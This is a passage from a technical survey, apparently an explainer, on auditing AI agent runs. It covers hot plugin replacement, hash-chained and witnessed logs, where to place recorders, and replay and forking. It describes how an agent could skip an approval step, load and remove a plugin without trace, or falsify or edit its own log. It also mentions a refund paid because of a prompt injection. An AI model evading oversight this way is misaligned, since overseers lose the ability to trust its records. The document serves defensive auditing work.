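| C3, local recovery | cₘ ⊥ cₙ ⇒ rec(cₘ) ⊆ p(cₘ) |
| C4, provider lookup | resolve(c, t) = Rₜ(c), with Rₜ = fold(e₁ … eₜ) |

C1 is about the state S that the harness uses to build the model's next input x. If S is stored outside the model call, any process that can read S can prepare the next round.

C2 requires the transcript T to contain the inverses. The inverse of the i-th change is gᵢ, and ρ_C(aᵢ) is what a new process recovers from the corresponding record. If gᵢ and ρ_C(aᵢ) are equivalent for every change, then recovery from the transcript, Φ_C(T), is equivalent to Φ_D, the recovery the original process would have carried out. C2 is hard to meet in practice because an inverse in Cordis is a function in memory, so the harness would have to save it in a form that another process can carry out, such as "remove the tool named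 email".

Under C3, if two components cₘ and cₙ are independent, the recovery data of cₘ stays in the process p(cₘ) where cₘ runs. Otherwise, a crash in shared recovery data could stop both components. C2 puts the inverses in a shared transcript, which seems to conflict with C3 unless C3 refers to the working data in memory and C2 to the persistent copy.

C4 covers finding the process that provides a service. Each process computes a routing table Rₜ by applying the broadcast events e₁ to eₜ in order, just as the bank computes a balance from its entries. Processes that have received the same events have the same table, provided that every process receives the events in the same order. Jia and colleagues add this requirement as one of several supporting rules. Another rule allows only one writer for each identifier.

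According to Jia and colleagues, an agent that meets the conditions and the supporting rules behaves equivalently to the single-process model, and dropping any of these requirements brings back the need for a host. They built software to this design, called Logos, and tested it by injecting faults. They treat the language model as a pure function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Real language models often don't, and they accept that the model may answer differently after a process is replaced. The equivalence therefore covers the agent's parts and their connections, but not what the agent does next.

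### Which plugin was active at step 40?

Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer at step 40, but the customer never receives the message. The log entry is "Email sent", which both versions of the email tool return. The bug in version 1.0 could have caused the failure if the developer installed version 1.1 at step 45, but not if they installed it before step 40.

The state at the end of the session does not help. Under the assumptions of the confluence theorem, it is equivalent in both cases, and the only email tool in the registry is version 1.1. An investigator needs a record of the changes, such as this one:

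| When | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Email tool 1.0 active; copies to the owner: off |
| Before step 38 | Email tool 1.0 stopped |
| Before step 38 | Email tool 1.1 active; copies to the owner: off |
| Before step 44 | Email tool 1.1: copies to the owner switched on |

Folding the events up to step 40 shows that version 1.1 was active and that the owner received no copy. The routing table in C4 has the same form, so an agent that meets C4 and keeps its broadcasts could answer part of the question. But Jia and colleagues' rules let a replacement process take over its predecessor's identifier. The identifier alone may not show that the code has changed, so the record also needs the version.

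The time in such a record should be when a plugin became active or stopped, because this can differ from when someone requested the change. A new plugin waits until its dependencies are available, and an old one stays until its users have finished.

A version number may not be enough either. Cordis has hot module replacement, a feature mainly for development that reloads the affected plugins when source files change. A developer who edits and saves a file can change what a tool does without changing its version number. A fingerprint of the code, computed at each load, would reveal the change.

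Some settings also change without a reload. An operator can tighten or loosen a plugin's file system access while the plugin is running, and Cordis applies the new limits at the next access. A log that records only starts and stops would not include these changes.

The Cordis configuration file lists each plugin's module, settings and whether it is switched on. If a plugin changes its own settings, the loader writes the change back to the file. The file therefore shows the current state but not the changes that led to it. An operator who keeps old copies can recover the sequence of changes, though matching those changes to steps in the session would require reliable timestamps.

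It is unconfirmed whether dsh writes plugin changes to the session log. DeepSeek's published list of logged items does not mention plugin starts, versions or settings, and Habr adds only the tool schemas, the formal descriptions of each tool's inputs. The rule that whatever reaches the model must be in the log doesn't require those plugin details. The lists describe what the model sees, so the code may record more. A user can test a particular release by replacing a plugin mid-session and searching the log file for the change.

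Without explicit entries, an investigator must rely on indirect signs. The request header can reveal a change in the settings dsh sends to a model. A new tool version is visible if its schema or description differs, but a bug fix like the one in version 1.1 usually changes neither. A replacement for the part that chooses which messages to keep would be visible only in the choices it makes.

These changes need not be difficult to record. noze reports that the dsh interface offers six named actions on an existing configuration row, and each could produce an event. The documentation for another harness, on the Rust documentation site docs.rs, describes a permanent record for switching models mid-session and credits Pi with the idea. The harness stores this record as structured data instead of a sentence, so that other programs can read it directly.

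Some plugins have no file. According to a guide on Agentpedia, dsh has a Creator mode for testing Cordis plugins in memory. The log should contain the plugin's source code if the agent wrote it through a tool call, but if a person pasted it in through the interface, the code may be lost when the process ends.

### Whether hot replacement is worth its complexity

Most users may never need to replace a plugin without a restart. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* gives the example of a Codex user who switches search services by changing two lines in a file and restarting, which takes two or three seconds. The author looked for an everyday case in which the dsh approach is clearly better and found none. Replacement without a restart helps only when a part keeps information in memory between turns and does not save it in the session log, and such parts are rare.

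Shi and colleagues consider restarts more disruptive, because a program loses its caches, connections and half-finished computations, and rebuilding them can take seconds to minutes. A good session log weakens this argument for hot replacement, because an agent loses less in a restart when it can recover more of its state from the log. The parts of an agent that benefit most from hot replacement are also the ones whose decisions are hardest to reconstruct afterwards.

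The case for hot replacement is stronger for agents that modify their own harness. An agent that writes itself a new tool every few minutes would spend much of its time restarting, and each restart would interrupt other tasks. A faulty modification could disable the process needed to repair it. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* accepts this argument and adds that an agent could replace its own control loop in dsh but not in Codex. It describes current models as capable of writing such a loop. Shi and colleagues more cautiously describe what a future harness may do.

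The safeguards for such an agent are limited. During hot module replacement, Cordis restores the previous version if a new module fails to load, for instance because of a syntax error. This check would not catch a control loop that loads correctly but then skips the request for the user's approval. The agent could also load a plugin, use it for one step and remove it. If the plugin's inverses are correct, the program's final state would contain no trace of it.

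The overseer's work is easier when a harness reads its plugins and settings only at startup, because one saved copy of the code and configuration covers every step until the next restart. With hot replacement, the harness has to log every change as it happens, and one missing entry can make the list of active plugins wrong for every later step.

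## How altered or missing log entries can be detected

An investigator using a session log needs to know whether it is still complete. An "append-only" log is not guaranteed to be, because the append-only rule usually applies only to the framework's own code.

Suppose the log is a plain text file on a developer's laptop, with one event per line, and the harness only ever adds lines. The developer could still open the file in a text editor, delete a warning from line 7 and save it, and the file would still look like a complete log. An agent with write access to the file could do the same. The file's modification date wouldn't reveal the edit, because an active log changes all the time and the owner of a computer can set dates freely. Some operating systems can mark a file as append-only, but an administrator can remove the mark.

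*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. On its five-level scale, fourteen frameworks are at the bottom and two, dsh and the coding agent aider, are one level up. dsh computes a checksum, a short value derived from the log's content, which can reveal a damaged file, but someone who edits the file on purpose can compute a new checksum. Language models did the scoring. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that qualified, but the human annotators did not re-check this property.

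### The hash chain

A cryptographic hash function H turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two texts that share one. SHA-256, the function most of the systems below use, produces 32 bytes. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

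The fingerprint h₅ depends on entry e₅ and h₄, h₄ depends on e₄ and h₃, and so on back to a fixed starting value h₀, so h₅ depends on all five entries and their order. Haber and Stornetta introduced the idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to stop people from back-dating a document even if the time-stamping service helped them.

Take a short log from the online shop:

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint |
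|---|---|---|
| e₁ | User: run the tests, then email the owner | h₁ |
| e₂ | Shell: run_tests.sh | h₂ |
| e₃ | 42 passed. Warning: a large discount makes the price negative | h₃ |
| e₄ | Email to the owner: "All tests pass." | h₄ |
| e₅ | Email sent | h₅ |

To check entry i, an auditor computes H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ) from the stored hᵢ₋₁ and compares the result with the stored hᵢ. Now suppose the developer deletes the warning from e₃ and then tries to cover it up:

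| What the developer changes | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₃ | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| e₃ and h₃ | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| e₃, h₃ and h₄ | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| e₃, h₃, h₄ and h₅ | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Each repair moves the failure to the next entry, until the last repair leaves no check failing. (If the auditor carries forward the recomputed fingerprints instead of using the stored ones, checks 3, 4 and 5 all fail in the first row.) A computer can make the repairs in a fraction of a second, since H is public and needs no password.

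*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to make altered entries harder to hide, using a secret key that changes after each entry. The machine uses the key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for entry j, then replaces the key with Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), where H is a one-way hash function, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over after entry 3 finds A₄ but can't recover A₃ from it, and so can't produce a valid code for an altered entry 3. A trusted second machine stores A₀ and can recompute every key to check the log.

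This protects an honest operator's log against a later break-in, but an operator who keeps a copy of A₀ can still rewrite the log. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, because the machine will then log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one takes something like a write-once disc or a paper printout. If the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one, it can send each entry there immediately.

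### Deleting an entry, and what a witness adds

The developer could also delete e₃ completely and rebuild the chain:

| Position | Original log | Rebuilt log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁, h₁ | e₁, h₁ |
| 2 | e₂, h₂ | e₂, h₂ |
| 3 | e₃, h₃ | e₄, k₃ = H(h₂, e₄) |
| 4 | e₄, h₄ | e₅, k₄ = H(k₃, e₅) |
| 5 | e₅, h₅ | (none) |

All four checks on the rebuilt log pass. Nothing in the file shows that it ever had a fifth entry, because its fingerprints are computed from only the remaining entries.

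A witness can expose the deletion. This is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If the witness stored 5 and h₅ before the deletion, the rebuilt log is one entry short. The developer might add a harmless entry to bring the count back to five, but the latest fingerprint still won't be h₅. If the log has since grown to eight entries, the auditor knows from the stored count to compare h₅ with the fingerprint at position 5.

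A log's fingerprint can be published in almost any public place, because the witness never needs to see the entries. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber with Surety's then-current fingerprint in the New York Times. To change the earlier records without being detected, someone would have to replace the printed copies of the newspaper.

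Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer contributes by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 agent events at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed only those to the last event, because no later event could reveal the change. They then built a second version of the log with its own valid chain, much as the developer does above. The chain alone detected none of the ten forgeries of this kind, while a comparison with fingerprints on a public blockchain detected all ten.

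Recording took about 48 microseconds per event. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing a fingerprint after every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. The operator can still rewrite any events recorded after the last published fingerprint, which at one event per second means up to 100 seconds of activity.

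A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits, and a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have agreed on an auditor. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute have no intermediary they both trust. The operator must not control whichever technology is used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if an append-only log is kept within the operator's own systems, the auditor still has to trust the operator.

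### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check one entry in a long log. To get from that entry to the witnessed fingerprint, the auditor has to work through everything that came after it. A Merkle tree shortens the path by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four entries:

aᵢ = H(eᵢ),  b₁ = H(a₁, a₂),  b₂ = H(a₃, a₄),  root = H(b₁, b₂)

The witness stores the root. To prove that e₃ is in the log, the operator gives the auditor e₃, a₄ and b₁. The auditor computes a₃ from e₃, then b₂ from a₃ and a₄, then the root from b₁ and b₂, and compares it with the witnessed root. This proof contains two fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains 20 fingerprints, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. With a hash chain of the same length, the proof for an entry in the middle would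 need at least one fingerprint for each of the 500,000 later entries, or about 16 megabytes.

Stornetta and two co-authors (1992) moved time-stamping from chains to trees. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed the method for logs kept by an untrusted party. Their prototype could prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events with 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. They also added a second short proof, which shows that the current log begins with exactly the entries covered by an earlier root. An auditor who saved last month's root can use this proof to check, without rereading the older entries, whether anyone has changed them.

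These proofs can reveal tampering only if someone requests them. An operator might also show a customer and a regulator different versions of the log, each with a valid root. Crosby and Wallach therefore want auditors to exchange the roots they receive, or the operator to publish them where everyone sees the same one. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Certificate Transparency with bringing the method to internet scale.

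### Proposals for agent records

Several groups are now applying these methods to agents. NovaFabric packs a whole agent run into a capsule, signs it, has a trusted service time-stamp it and enters it in a Merkle log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard record format with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another of many overlapping drafts, lists its competitors and states that neither chaining nor signing records is new.

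A session log may contain customer data that the operator later has to erase, but removing an entry breaks the chain. This problem is less pressing for website certificates, which are public anyway. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that keeps its audit chain off the agent's machine, avoids it by chaining only fingerprints of the content and storing the content itself separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, leaves the row in place and appends an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see whether the system allowed or refused an action, but can no longer read the details.

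### Halo-record

Halo-record is a free Python package by Brian Kuan that developers can add to an existing agent to record its activity. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, from August 2026, puts it at about 5,300 lines of code. The package writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. It never logs raw arguments, only a hash of them and a redacted summary. The redaction looks for common patterns of passwords and personal data, so a secret in an unusual format could end up in the summary. An investigator who already has the text of a suspicious email can hash it and look for a match, but cannot recover an unknown email from its hash.

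The package's documentation, published under the name Halo, specifies how to compute each record's fingerprint. The recorder takes the record, including the previous record's fingerprint but not its own, converts it to a standard form so that the same data always produces the same bytes, and applies SHA-256. The first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous fingerprint. The calculation uses no secret, so a customer can check the chain without asking the vendor for anything.

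For the same reason, the vendor can edit the chain and seal it again, as the last row of the table of edits above shows. Without an outside witness, the chain reveals only edits by people who can't or don't recompute it. The documentation nevertheless claims that a chain the vendor keeps proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, and that only completeness needs a witness. When Kuan presented the package on Hacker News as brian_kuan, in *Show HN*, one reader asked why the holder of a chain couldn't edit and reseal it. Kuan agreed that the protection comes from publishing fingerprints on a schedule, and added that a customer would notice if the vendor skipped one.

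Kuan's Halo documentation acknowledges that an operator can delete an embarrassing day's records and rebuild the chain, or never log an event at all. Halo has a command that compares the log with a witness's values and returns what it calls a completeness verdict. This check can reveal the deleted day if the witness stored a fingerprint before the deletion, but it can't reveal an event that was never logged, because the witness's count never included it.

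The remaining obstacle is finding a witness that customers trust. A vendor can run its own witness, but that proves nothing to anyone else. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

### Events that were never recorded, or recorded falsely

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if every event has an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses cannot establish completeness when they cover only what the operator submits.

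The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, and so are its signatures and the fingerprints that the witness holds. Any check that uses only these records must return the same result in both. If the result is that a person approved every email, it is wrong for the second history.

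Confirming a claim is harder than refuting it. If the list of approvals is complete, one email without an approval refutes the claim that "a person approves every external email". To confirm the claim, an auditor needs a record from someone else that would have shown any unapproved email.

Dai and colleagues tested the same limit in practice. They gave aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger, which the test environment kept outside the harness, revealed the falsification every time.

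Log entries can be missing without anyone intending to omit them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified program, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, because of this or a similar rejection. Every entry in those records was true, and a hash chain over them would have verified despite the missing calls.

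### Where to put the recorder

The ledger worked because something other than the harness wrote it. What such a second recorder can see depends on where it sits:

| Position | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Library inside the agent's process | Tool calls with their arguments, approvals | Actions outside the code it wraps, such as those of a script |
| Harness | The model's input, compactions, plugin changes | Anything the harness drops or gets wrong |
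| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | What a remote server did with a request |
| Network gateway | Destination, operation, outcome | Changes to local files; traffic that takes another route |
| Tool's own server | What it received and changed | Why the agent acted; who acted, if several users share an account |

Kuan put halo-record in the agent's process so that it could record database reads and file writes, which a proxy for model traffic would miss. However, a recorder in the process stops when the process does, and whoever runs the agent can switch it off. A recorder in the harness has the same two weaknesses, but it is still necessary because only the harness has both the full history and the shortened version that the model received.

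An operating-system recorder records activity from outside the agent's process. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) use eBPF, a feature that lets small monitoring programs run inside the operating system's core. AgentLoupe reads the agent's requests to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption. It numbers each new prompt and attaches that number to the programs and files that result from it. If run_tests.sh empties the customer database, such a recorder could show which program the script started and which server it connected to. The developer doesn't have to change the agent, but whoever administers the machine also controls the recorder.

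A gateway can run on a machine that another team controls. The design in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) records the target system, the operation, the resource and the outcome without inspecting the content. For the shop's email, it would record that the agent sent a message through the mail service, but not that the message left out the warning. A gateway's log is good evidence that no outside actions are missing only if all the agent's outside traffic has to pass through the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced this in their final series of tests by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy.

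The ledger combines records from a proxy, which logs every request to the model and every reply, and a second recorder, which logs the programs started and the files changed. A script then looks for events that appear in only the ledger or only the session log. In the series with the confined network, this comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of the 84 unaltered ones. The model provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. Checking the ledger against these copies would have exposed even an operator who rewrote it.

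The second position mattered most when the harness misled the model as well. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues had a small program change failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the log received them. The proxy recorded the false result because that was what the harness sent. But the recorder of programs had the test's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where tests had failed. The recorder stores no other output, so it would miss a false detail in the result of a test that really passed.

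The tool's own server is closest to the effect of an action, and its records are much more useful when an auditor can match them with the agent's log. In an example Zhao constructed, an authorization server records at 10:02:11 that a user approved an email with a specific recipient and attachment. The agent logs the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. Because the three separately written records agree, the auditor can accept that a person approved this email.

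Later in the example, the gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log, which has a valid signature, shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor cannot tell which happened because the gateway recorded only the account. Zhao proposes that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

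## Replaying and forking a recorded run

An investigator who trusts a session log can use it to find out how the run went. Many frameworks offer "replay" for this purpose, but the word covers three different operations:

- **Reading back:** a person or a program looks through the recorded events.
- **Rebuilding:** the harness's code runs again, and whenever it asks for a model or tool response, it gets the recorded one. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal recover this way.
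- **Re-running:** the agent does the task again with new model and tool calls.

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know why the agent's email left out the warning about negative prices. Reading back the log shows the warning in a test result, and rebuilding the model's input shows that compaction had removed it. A re-run might produce an email that mentions the warning, but this would only show that the agent can write one, and the owner would receive a second email.

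| Question | Reading back | Rebuilding | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model see? | Whatever the log stores directly | The harness's input at each step, given the original code | What the model sees this time |
| What did the agent do? | The recorded calls | The recorded calls, with a check that the code leads to them | What it does this time |
| What changed in the world? | What the tools reported | What the tools reported | Nothing about the original run; it may cause new changes |
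| Why did it act this way? | Any reasoning in the log | Which events and code led to each request | How often it acts this way, after many re-runs |

### How ActiveGraph records a run

Nakajima designed the ActiveGraph runtime to rebuild and fork recorded runs. Its working state is a graph of objects, such as companies and research questions, and the relations between them. Routines called behaviors react to changes in the graph. When a user asks it to investigate a company, one behavior adds the company to the graph, another reacts by writing research questions about it, and others look for answers. A behavior can call a model or a tool, and the runtime records each behavior's actions as events.

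Each event has six fields. This is the fourth event of a run about a company called Northwind Robotics:

| Field | Content in this event |
|---|---|
| Identifier | evt_004 |
| Type | An object was created |
| Payload | The company Northwind Robotics |
| Actor | The company-planning behavior |
| Caused by | evt_002 |
| Timestamp | When it happened |

In event 7, another behavior calls a model to generate research questions. The event's "caused by" pointer leads to event 4, which leads to event 2, where the user set the goal. The pointer identifies only the event that triggered a behavior. The behavior can also read other parts of the graph, so its result may depend on events outside this chain.

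### The cache and the determinism contract

To rebuild a run without calling the model, ActiveGraph looks up each recorded response under a key that it computes from the whole request:

key = H(system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions, output format)

H is a hash function, as in a hash chain. When a behavior runs again and builds the same request, the runtime computes the same key and returns the recorded response. For tools, the key consists of the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. This key is ambiguous if the agent repeats a call. The shop's agent ran run_tests.sh with the same arguments before and after its edit and got different results, so a runtime would also need the order of events to return the right result each time.

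Changing one character in a request changes its key. If a behavior writes the current time into its prompt, the key will be different a minute later and the runtime won't find the recorded response. Nakajima therefore sets rules for behaviors in what he calls the determinism contract. A behavior must not read the clock, draw random numbers or generate unique identifiers itself. It takes the time from the event's timestamp and identifiers from a generator in the runtime that repeats the same sequence. It may get outside input only through the framework's model and tool calls, and it must not depend on global variables that change between uses.

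As with Temporal, the model itself doesn't have to be deterministic, because the runtime stores its answers.

ActiveGraph can find violations of these rules during a replay, but it doesn't check the rules in advance. In strict mode, the runtime reruns the behaviors, compares each new event with the recorded one, and raises an error that identifies the first event that differs. In permissive mode, the default when loading a run, a behavior whose prompt has changed makes a new model call. A permissive replay can therefore mix old and new responses, so an investigator should use strict mode.

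Nakajima's claim that a successful strict replay proves the run is reproducible is slightly too strong. A behavior that breaks the contract by checking whether it is morning or afternoon will pass if the replay happens at the same time of day. Strict replay also tests only whether the code and the log agree, so if a tool returned a false result, the behaviors will react to it as before and the replay will succeed.

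Strict replay could help an investigator work out which version of a plugin was active. If two versions of the part that selects messages build different requests, only one will match the log. This wouldn't work for the two versions of the shop's email tool, because a replay returns the recorded "Email sent" without running either.

### What the 671-event example tested

Nakajima's main example is a run that investigates three companies and writes a memo on each. It produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The final graph contained 76 relations and 93 objects, including 24 questions and 25 claims. One claim is that Northwind's third-quarter revenue grew 28% to $42 million. The log links that claim to the behavior and model request that produced it, the source document, and the supporting evidence.

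All the model and tool responses in the example come from files recorded in advance. The example runs offline in under thirty seconds, and two runs produce logs that are identical byte for byte. This shows that ActiveGraph's own code behaves the same way twice when it gets the same responses. The example does not test a live model or a rival system. The project's repository also contains demonstrations with live models, but Nakajima reports no results from them and does not claim that ActiveGraph does tasks better than other software.

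### What a fork costs

A fork in ActiveGraph copies a run's events up to a chosen point and then continues with live calls. Suppose a run had 200 steps and a developer wants to try a different setting from step 150 onwards. The runtime rebuilds the first 149 steps from recorded responses, so the developer pays only for the 51 new steps, or 25.5% of the price of a full run if every step costs the same.

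Later steps cost more in an agent like Codex, which resends its whole history with each request. If the input grows evenly, so that step k costs k units, the fork's share of the full price is:

(150 + 151 + … + 200) / (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 8,925 / 20,100 ≈ 44%

Compaction and providers' discounts for repeated input would change this figure. Rebuilding the earlier steps also takes computing time. ActiveGraph has no snapshots yet, so it has to replay every log from the beginning, even one with a million events.

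A fork restores the agent's state but not anything outside the agent, such as the files on disk. If the developer forks the shop's run just before the agent edits price.py, the recorded responses describe the old file, while the file on disk already contains the fix. The developer also needs a copy of the files from that moment. The new branch may also send the owner a second email.

### Why a re-run differs even at temperature zero

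The model requests in Nakajima's log are labeled "deterministic" because their temperature is zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

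The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens. If two tokens have nearly the same score, this can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab found that text generation isn't affected by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation for these differences. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control who else is using the server.

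The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes based on this idea. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations of each by comparing the model's scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. One category covered whether the server reuses its earlier work on the same opening text, which matters for agents because they repeatedly resend their history. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen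 token. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine and formally proved that such differences can't arise in it under stated assumptions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Providers rarely offer deterministic inference, partly because it slows their servers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. The slowdown may become less of an obstacle. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report times per token only 1.04 to 1.17 times those of the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. But Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this determinism holds only on the same hardware with the same software version. An operator who wants to repeat a run a year later would have to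 preserve both.

### How small differences grow in an agent

Small differences in a model's output matter more when an agent acts on what it writes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, in which agents attempted 500 programming tasks ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repetitions of the same combination. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced this variation. It only delayed the first difference between runs, in one combination from a median of token 5 to token 56.

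In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a change to Django, a web framework. It then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and succeeded.

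Total scores can hide such differences. *MemCode* (2026) ran 1,540 questions six times through a system based on GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, and the number of correct answers varied by only 13. This is reassuring for a benchmark, but an investigator usually wants to know about one particular run.

### Changed models and a changed world

Users of a hosted model may not know whether a re-run uses the same model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, lists silent model updates and replaced calculation code among the reasons why identical requests get different answers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names in 584 runs of a machine-learning task, but the hosting services chose which build of each model to use, and nobody recorded the choice. Results typically varied more between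 identical runs of one agent and model than average results varied between the different agent-model pairings. A log that contains only the model's name may therefore not identify the model.

If a provider retires a model, its customers can still read the log and rebuild the run from recorded responses, but they can't re-run it with that model. They can avoid this by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy. With a hosted model, they can at least choose a dated version where the provider offers one.

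The outside world can also change between runs. If the shop's developer re-runs the task a week later, price.py already contains the fix, so the tests pass and the agent has nothing to repair. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source of variation by giving agents ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Any remaining difference then comes from the model. An investigator could similarly replay recorded tool results, but only until the agent makes a call that the original run never made.

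### One fork is one sample

Nakajima presents forks as an efficient and sound way to examine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. ActiveGraph can list the objects and relations that differ between a fork and the original run, but some of these differences may be due to chance.

Suppose the shop's agent leaves the warning out of its email in 30% of continuations from a certain point, and the original run was one of these. The developer forks the run at that point and makes a change that has no effect. The new email still has a 70% chance of including the warning, and if it does, the developer will probably conclude that the change worked.

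The same problem affects *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which studies agents that search for documents. It deletes one of ten search results, keeps everything the agent did before that step and lets the agent continue from there. The study attributes any later difference to the deleted document "and to nothing else". This is justified only if the agent would have repeated exactly the same steps when rerun with the document left in.

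To test a change, the developer needs two groups of forks from the same point, one with the change and one without. If each group has n forks and the shares of good outcomes are p₁ with the change and p₀ without it, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

Suppose the developer adds the warning to the compaction summary. Even without this change, the agent sometimes runs the tests again and sees the warning, so some of the unchanged forks mention it too. Here are two possible results with 20 forks in each group:

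| Warning mentioned, old summary | Warning mentioned, new summary | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 65 points | 42 to 88 points |
| 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 points | −16 to 46 points |

The top row is good evidence that the summary matters. The bottom row is compatible with no effect, or even a harmful one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 45% and 60%, the developer would need about 170 forks in each group. At 51 steps per fork, as in the earlier example, the two groups would take 17,340 steps, or about 87 full runs.

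### Finding the step that mattered

An investigator may not know which step to change. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that pays a refund because a customer's message contained hidden instructions. The step that paid the refund only carried out a decision made at an earlier step. Shah's software goes back to each step in turn, has the model choose again, lets the run continue many times, and measures how often the bad outcome occurs.

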